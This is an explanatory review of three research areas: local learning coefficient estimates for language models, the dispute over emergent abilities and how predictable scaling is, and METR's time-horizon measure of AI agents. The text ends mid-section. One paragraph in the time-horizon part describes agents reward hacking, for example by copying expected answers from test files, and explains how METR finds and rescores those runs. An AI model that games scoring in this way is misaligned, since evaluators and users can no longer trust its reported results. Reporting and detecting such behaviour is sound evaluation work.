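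In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, changes in the loss can be less obvious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports that Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC changed at the same points in training as identifiable steps in the formation of internal structure. The review calls this the central empirical result of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in networks during training. It adds that the evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers detected the transitions and matched them to known events after training had ended. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the LLC estimator to reinforcement learning agents.

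### Estimates for large language models

The largest language model with a published LLC estimate appears to be Pythia-6.9B. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU. Pythia's developers released copies of these open models, called checkpoints, from many points in training, including 154 for Pythia-1B. At 3.5 hours per estimate, 154 checkpoints would take 539 hours on one H200.

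As an independent check, Urdshals and colleagues compared the LLC with how far they could compress each model. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values, and within selected ranges of checkpoints the relation was almost linear, with R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of the models the LLC rose throughout training, so anything else that rose steadily would also have correlated with it.

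Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values are not believable. Their estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, while a regular model with only 1,000 parameters would have an LLC of 500. The sampler also seems to have moved far from the trained model. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' average loss was about 3.3 higher than the trained model's, so the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by a factor of about 28. The volume law describes the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, and a model damaged this badly is far from that limit.

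Ji, Wang and Sun found direct evidence of this problem in Pythia-1B (*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, 2026). Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they confined the sampler tightly enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except the confinement.

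They therefore measured the curvatures themselves, for each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 larger blocks called MLPs). If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ adds

½ · sμ/(1 + sμ)

to the estimate, where s is nβ multiplied by the square of the distance the sampler may roam. With s = 10,000, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 adds 0.495, almost the full 1/2, and one with a curvature of 0.000001 adds only 0.005. Raising s to a million increases that second contribution to 0.25. The estimate is in effect a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds 1/s.

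Such a count would be stable if the curvatures fell into two well-separated groups, because any s between the groups would give the same count. Pythia-1B had no such gap, and the count grew about 15-fold between s = 10,000 and s = 1,000,000, roughly in proportion to s^0.6. The quartic terms, the first correction to the quadratic shape, changed the estimate by only 0.032% at s = 10,000. Within the region where the predictions hold, the estimator therefore measured little beyond ordinary curvature, and its value depended on the researcher's choice of s.

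*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a similar problem on a smaller scale. Sampler settings fixed for one network did not transfer to another, where they gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 for the whole model. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative. Because estimates are sensitive to the settings, Urdshals and colleagues keep them fixed and compare checkpoints of one model. This works only if the error stays roughly constant during training, which they describe as a hypothesis.

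### Unfinished training and the choice of data

The definition assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, where the estimate could not be negative. Developers usually stop training a language model while the loss is still falling, so some nearby parameter settings have a lower loss. If the sampler drifts towards them, the average loss can fall below the starting loss, which makes the estimate negative.

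Ji and colleagues avoid this by replacing the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the altered model's predicted probabilities differ from the trained model's. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of the new loss. While the original LLC describes how tightly the data constrain the weights, the new version describes how far the weights can move before the trained model's predictions change, whether or not those predictions are correct.

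Both versions depend on the inputs. In a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the data determine both weights if the two inputs vary independently, and λ = 1. If x₂ always equals x₁, the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, and λ falls to 1/2 for the same weights. A report of a language model's LLC is therefore incomplete unless it names the text used to measure it. Urdshals and colleagues used the Pile, Pythia's training data, while Ji and colleagues used strings of nested brackets.

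### Correcting for known symmetries

Some free directions are known in advance, so a sampler need not discover them. In September 2026, Varadarajan, More and colleagues, in *Symmetries and Singularities*, worked out the correction for part of an attention head, the component that determines how much each position in the input draws on every other. An attention head has a query matrix A and a key matrix B, each with d rows and k columns, and the attention scores depend only on the product ABᵀ. Multiplying A by any invertible k × k matrix can be undone by a matching change to B, so k² directions have no effect. If A and B have full rank, the remaining directions are all constrained, and

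λ = (2dk − k²)/2

With d = k = 1, this gives 1/2, the value for the two-weight network with the product 6. With d = 1,000 and k = 100, the head's two matrices contain 200,000 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = 100,000, and the correction for symmetry lowers this to 95,000. The symmetry reduces λ by a fraction k/(2d), so for narrow heads it explains only a small part of the gap between the parameter count and the estimates for Pythia. The coefficient is lower still when the product the model has to learn has a rank below k, because the loss then rises more slowly than a quadratic in some directions. Symmetries that only rearrange a finite number of settings, such as swapping units, create no free directions and leave λ unchanged.

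Researchers can use the formula to test samplers against an exact value in a component that language models also use, which they could not do with deep linear networks. The setting is still narrow, because Varadarajan and colleagues analyse a graph transformer in which only A and B can change, and a teacher network of the same form supplies the correct answers. They also assume that the inputs vary enough to reveal every change in ABᵀ, and they leave running the sampler to future work.

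### From the coefficient to behaviour

Two networks can behave identically and have different LLCs. Suppose a model computes w₁w₂²x, the correct output is always zero, and the loss is w₁²w₂⁴. The weights (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the correct output for every input. Near (0, 1) the loss rises like w₁², so λ = 1/2, while near (1, 0) it rises like w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4. The LLC is attractive because it is sensitive to how a network computes its answers, and so could in principle separate memorisation from a general rule when the loss is the same. But for the same reason, nobody can infer a network's behaviour from its LLC alone.

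Ji and colleagues tested how well the geometry matches what the parts of a model do. They first identified 26 components of Pythia-1B that help it close nested brackets, by altering or removing the output of individual components. In the final model, they ranked all 144 components by estimated LLC and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They also followed the count of constrained directions through training. Changes in the count tracked changes in a component's effect moderately well for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit (0.47), but barely for the 26 inside it (0.09). Once a component in the circuit has formed, it gains influence by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which does not raise the count.

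The same kind of sampling has proved more useful for questions about a specific behaviour. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers and tended to prefer long ones. They estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change the loss on a benchmark, averaged across the sampled settings, rather than reporting an LLC. They then retrained the model with the examples reweighted. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer had the longer or more elaborate format, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer had it.

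## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow

As developers train larger language models on more data with more computation, the models' average loss on ordinary text falls smoothly. Researchers can fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. Scores on particular tasks change less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

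One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 2020, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Their score then jumped at 13 billion parameters, and that of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had suggested.

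Researchers then disagreed about whether such jumps happened in the models or only in the scores. The answer matters for safety, because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning as three-digit addition did.

### How gradual improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scores were responsible. Their first premise is that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as

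L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is positive and α is negative. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token. Therefore p = exp(−L), which also changes smoothly.

The second premise is that the researcher chooses a metric that marks an answer correct only if all k tokens are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p passes with probability p^k. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent, but found that the formula gives curves of the right shape. The last premise is that the researcher tests only a few models, on too few questions to tell a very low score from zero.

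Suppose that the answer has ten tokens and that the loss halves whenever the model becomes four times larger:

| Relative model size | Probability of a correct token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Probability of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 43 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 183 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

From the first row to the second, the number of wrong tokens falls from five to two, while the exact-match score rises about 110-fold. The smallest model gets about one answer in a thousand right, but on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of scoring zero. On a test of 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, so the ability would no longer seem absent.

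### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and found smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^k implies. Four models provide few points for judging whether a curve is smooth, but scoring the same outputs both ways isolates the effect of the metric well.

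They next examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. To find possible jumps, they divided the range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. Four evenly spaced scores give 3, while scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% give 8.5. By this measure, at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed emergence. In a separate list that Wei compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

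That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks used each metric. The test on LaMDA is more informative. LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities the model gives to the options.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly when scored on single images, but their scores jumped when they had to classify several images in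 a row correctly to earn a point. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created every reported one, and the paper explicitly left open that language models might have emergent abilities.

### Replies to the metric explanation

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that exact match can disguise gradual improvement, but Wei later defended the metric in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that although 37 may be closer than −2.591, any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. *Emergent abilities and grokking* uses the comparison of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the task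 has a threshold for success. A long calculation or a computer program often has one, because it works only if every step is right.

Some jumps also persisted under different metrics. Wei pointed to a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself had a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) studied MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a similar Chinese benchmark. Once a model's loss on its training text fell below a threshold, its accuracy, the probability it gave the correct option and its Brier score all began to improve. On some tasks, the jump also has a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval task of a given difficulty, whichever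 metric is used.

Wei's other objection was that a smooth curve found after the event is useful only if researchers could have used it to make predictions beforehand, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. As the table above shows, if a forecast puts p between 0.85 and 0.95, the exact-match score on ten tokens could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. For most real tasks, researchers also don't know how many steps must go right or which ones. They may therefore predict a model's loss precisely without knowing what the model will be able to do.

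### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In multiple-choice tests the model picks only one option, so a jump in scores can't be explained by the need to get a long chain of tokens right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these scores are calculated for five families of models on 12 benchmarks. The evaluator starts with the log probability of the correct option, converts it to a probability, divides by the total probability of the available options, and checks whether the correct option has the highest probability.

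For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training computation. On a benchmark of school science questions, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the division, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the correlations for accuracy were lower still.

After the division, the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives the others 0.2 each, but wrongly if it gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. A forecast of the correct option's probability cannot distinguish the two cases. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the wrong options, changing from 0.48 to 0.615 in this example. Accordingly, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues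 found that using the Brier score did not restore predictability. The 2023 remedy of replacing a discontinuous metric with a continuous one can therefore smooth a curve without making it easier to forecast.

### How often task scores follow a trend

Emergence is only one way a task score can depart from a simple trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) followed a predictable curve. Scores on the other 28 variously fell as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

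The trends also depended on choices that seem unimportant. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on some common text. For one question-answering task, models trained on one collection seemed better at a given loss when the common text was web pages, but models trained on another seemed better when it was computer code. On a test of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in one project's results but followed a clean curve in another's. The projects differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used data from only these two projects, so 39% is not an estimate for tasks in general. Some trends may also be missing because the range of models was narrow. A reading test showed no trend in one project but showed one in the other, which covered a wider range of losses.

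Predictions can be more accurate when training conditions vary less. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and predicted scores directly from the training budget. For models with up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tasks. The ten-token example suggests why the logarithm helps. Minus the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the loss per token, so it follows a power law if the loss does.

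In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to extrapolate scores on 66 tasks instead of using a fixed formula. The researchers gave the network data from the first 20% of a training run, including the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 pieces of text instead of just their average. It predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though they gave that formula the true future loss. Two models with the same average loss can make different errors, and the network could use that difference. An average error of two points still allows for much larger errors on the few tasks where scores jump.

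### The same training with a different seed

Most scaling curves use a single training run at each model size. Training involves chance, because a number called the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

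This split can turn a gradual change into a jump. Suppose that a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises with size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39.0% | 5% |
| Large | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| Very large | 95% | 85.8% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, while the most common result jumps from 5% to 90%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see a jump, but the size at which it occurs depends partly on chance. There is also a 21% chance that some larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their addition models. The most common accuracy jumped, while the average and the share of successful runs changed gradually.

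When Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, the two groups remained, so the split was not an artefact of exact match. They also found a real threshold at three layers, below which no run succeeded. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that threshold, so a researcher with one run per size would overestimate the size that the task requires.

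Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead reset the final layers of two Qwen models and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 different resets. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at or above 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above 25%. The split persisted when they measured loss instead of accuracy. However, it mainly reflects whether a run learned to answer in the required format, which is a modest ability, and resetting a few layers is not the same as training from scratch.

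Complete training runs are available for smaller models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that results were largely stable across seeds. Averages over many tasks can be stable while individual abilities vary. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across tasks, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. The training method under study improved the average with every seed, while its effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

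### Jumps within a single training run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each size trained with ten random seeds. In one task, the model sees a series of numbers, then the beginning of the same series again, and has to continue it. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do this, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds at any given size.

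Their metric was the probability that the model gave to a single correct token. This is the p of the 2023 argument, before it is raised to a power, and according to the first premise it should have changed smoothly. Instead, it stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. At the same time, several attention heads began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers imposed the new attention patterns on up to 16 heads of the checkpoint before the jump, it recovered most of the later performance. The jump therefore reflected a change inside the network, and the main obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

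Such jumps can occur while the average loss falls smoothly. If one token in 100,000 depends on a skill, and learning the skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1, the average falls by about 0.00005. A model that learns thousands of skills at different times will have a smooth loss curve made of many small drops. The first premise of the 2023 argument holds for the average loss but can fail for the tokens that a particular task needs. Baherwani and colleagues tested only simple abilities, mostly with a single prompt for each, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They leave open whether more complex abilities in larger models behave the same way.

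### The part that comes from the metric

Exact-match scoring and small tests explain why GPT-3's arithmetic scores stayed near zero and then rose steeply. Both patterns disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers or asked more questions. Scoring and test size cannot explain a jump in the probability of a single token, or two groups of runs that remain separate under a continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases of emergence but not all.

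The model size at which an ability appears is not stable, even when the jump is real. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that better training data could lower it, and the experiments with seeds show that it can change when only the random seed changes. A more repeatable measure is the share of training runs that acquire the ability at a given size, with a stated training method and test. Nobody can afford enough training runs of the largest models to estimate that share.

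The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable these jumps are and could not yet tell whether new methods would make them easier to forecast. Later that year, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reported using an early sign inside the network to predict when induction heads would form in individual training runs. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The forecasts had calibrated error ranges, and the researchers measured the false alarm rate on runs in which they had prevented the ability from forming. The method also passed a transfer test whose criteria they had fixed in advance. However, induction heads are among the best understood mechanisms in language models. For an ability whose mechanism nobody has identified, researchers would not know which early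 sign to look for.

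## The length of task an AI agent can complete

Studies of emergence follow one task at a time, but a measure of an agent's overall progress has to cover tasks that range from trivial to very hard. An ordinary benchmark stops being informative once scores near 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI agents, rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR's estimates rise from a few seconds at most for GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026), and are higher still for later models.

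The chart of these estimates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but it measures only the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. A two-hour horizon refers to that difficulty, not to how long the agent works alone, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

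### Timing people

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the set of 228 tasks that METR switched to in January 2026. Sixty-six are short software tasks. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, which has longer research tasks such as making machine-learning code run better. The shortest task takes a person one second, and the longest takes more than 20 hours.

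METR times most of the tasks by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they probably take longer than an expert would in an ordinary job, because they are new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

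METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. Nine months after the 2025 paper, one of its main researchers wrote in a note for METR that using ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%, and that counting failed attempts would also increase them. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. When no usable time exists, a researcher or an outside expert estimates one.

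These times are noisy. In a March 2026 study of how sensitive its results are, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor is four for estimated times. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take three hours or twenty.

### From repeated runs to a curve

METR has each agent make six independent attempts at every task and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

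success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal (h/t)^β. When t = h, the odds are 1, or 50%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, and solving (h/t)^β = 4 for t gives

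80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose that h is 12 hours. With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12/10.1, or about 1.2 hours. With β = 0.8, it is 12/5.7, or about 2.1 hours. Two agents with the same headline number can therefore differ a great deal in the work one could safely give them:

| Human time for the task | Success with β = 0.6 | Success with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
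| 3 hours | 70% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 25% |

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between them. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person therefore explains only part of what makes it hard for an agent.

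The 228 tasks fall into about 80 families. Similar tasks carry less information than independent ones, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. To get a confidence interval, it resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and fits the curve again each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the set, and does not account for error in the human times.

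### What the agent's loop adds

Unlike a model answering exam questions, an agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Small differences in the scaffold can add up over a long task. If an agent must take 100 steps and has a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each one, it finishes 37% of the time. Raising that chance to 99.5%, perhaps through clearer error messages, raises the success rate to 61%. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so the effect is usually milder.

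Before the main test, METR tries each model on a separate, smaller set of tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The horizon is therefore a measure of the model and scaffold together. When METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks under both. METR reports that the estimate fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3, but rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates differed significantly between the two systems only for GPT-4o and o3. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one system and 119 with the other. The scaffold matters for some models, but the choice of tasks had a larger effect in this comparison.

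Every run also has time and token limits. Long tasks use more tokens, so a tight limit causes failures mainly on the longer tasks and makes the horizon look shorter than it is. METR checks afterwards whether the limits were too tight. It also has to repair tasks, and in the January revision it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily exploit the scoring.

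Reward hacking means passing a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, for instance by copying the expected answers from the test files. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. If an agent passes a ten-hour task in all six runs by copying the answers, its success rate on that task drops from 100% to 0% when the reviewers mark those runs as failures. The horizon therefore depends partly on human judgements about what counts as cheating, and there are few long tasks over which errors in those judgements could average out.

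### Running out of long tasks

To find an agent's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By early 2026, METR had too few longer ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because only a handful of unsolved tasks keep the estimate from being higher. When resampling leaves out several of them, the fitted curve reaches a 50% success rate at a length far beyond that of the longest task.

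METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". A month later, Anthropic gave METR access to Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic.

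Adding long tasks makes the estimate more precise. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had been timed completing only five of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimated. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week, and the person may fail to complete it.

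Cotra also questions whether the time one person would need measures the difficulty of long projects. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. But a project that would take one person a month can usually be split, and a year-long one nearly always can. METR already refuses to count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. If most long software projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on any project, however long it would take one person. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed using the calendar time that a large team would need instead. Cotra doubts that projects can be divided so cleanly, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

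### What other reasonable analyses give

The March 2026 study followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's software, which had included a penalty on β² (a technique called regularisation). The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which inflates the 50% horizon of a strong agent. Suppose the data show clearly that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 1.2 hours, but include few tasks long enough for it to fail half the time. The horizon is then 12 hours if β = 0.6, but less than 7 hours if β = 0.8. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

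The correct curve can also be distorted by results it makes very unlikely, because the fitting method chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. A failure where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much as a failure where it gives 50%. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the method flattens the curve to fit those failures. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

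METR then tried other analyses that seemed about as reasonable as its own:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent or leading models |
|---|---|
| Curves of a different shape | Down by up to 35% |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%; Opus 4.6 down 40% |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% |
| Correction for noise in the human times | Down about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
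| A different sample of tasks | Up or down by a factor of about 2 |

For Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on those tasks could explain the difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. Almost all of the difference came from the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. The model also did unusually well on other optimisation tasks, so METR thinks the scores are genuine. Even so, a few of the 228 tasks changed the estimate by almost five hours.

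The correction for noise addresses a subtler bias. When task lengths are uncertain, the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated, so an agent that solves them seems to have a longer horizon than it has. METR could not remove the noise, so it added more, measured how much the horizon rose and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolation goes beyond the data, which explains the wide range in the table.

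Most of these changes stay within the published interval, but this is weak reassurance because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model with the same slope, β, for every agent best fit the tasks that METR had held back, which suggests that there isn't enough data to estimate a separate slope for each agent. The 80% horizon depends on that slope, so differences between agents' 80% horizons are less reliable than they look on the chart.

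### Why the growth rate is steadier than the horizons

Researchers who use the chart to forecast care less about any one agent's horizon than about the doubling time, which is the time the longest horizon takes to double. Some errors in the horizons don't affect the doubling time. In the formula for success, h and t appear only as the ratio h/t, so if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon comes out twice as long too. Suppose that agents released four months apart have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. Correcting the error halves these to 0.5, 1 and 2 hours, but the doubling time is still four months. On a logarithmic chart, multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

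If the listed task lengths are wrong by a factor that grows with length, the estimated doubling time is wrong too. For example, a rise in horizons from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years is six doublings, or one every four months. If the short tasks are listed correctly but the long ones really take half as long as listed, the rise is to 8 hours, which is five doublings, or one every 4.8 months. The effect is modest because the horizons span such a wide range.

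*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the human times to test how much they affect the results. Applying an error as large as the typical difference between people to all tasks moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts, which show that a task takes at least as long as the person spent on it, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and the gap between those two increases is a fifth of one doubling. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

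That correction raises the horizons, while METR's correction for noise lowers them by a similar amount, so the direction of any overall error is unclear. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data cannot rule out. If so, the times for the long tasks are too short compared with those for the easy ones, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows.

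The choice of tasks affects the doubling time much more. METR compared the trend before and after the January revision:

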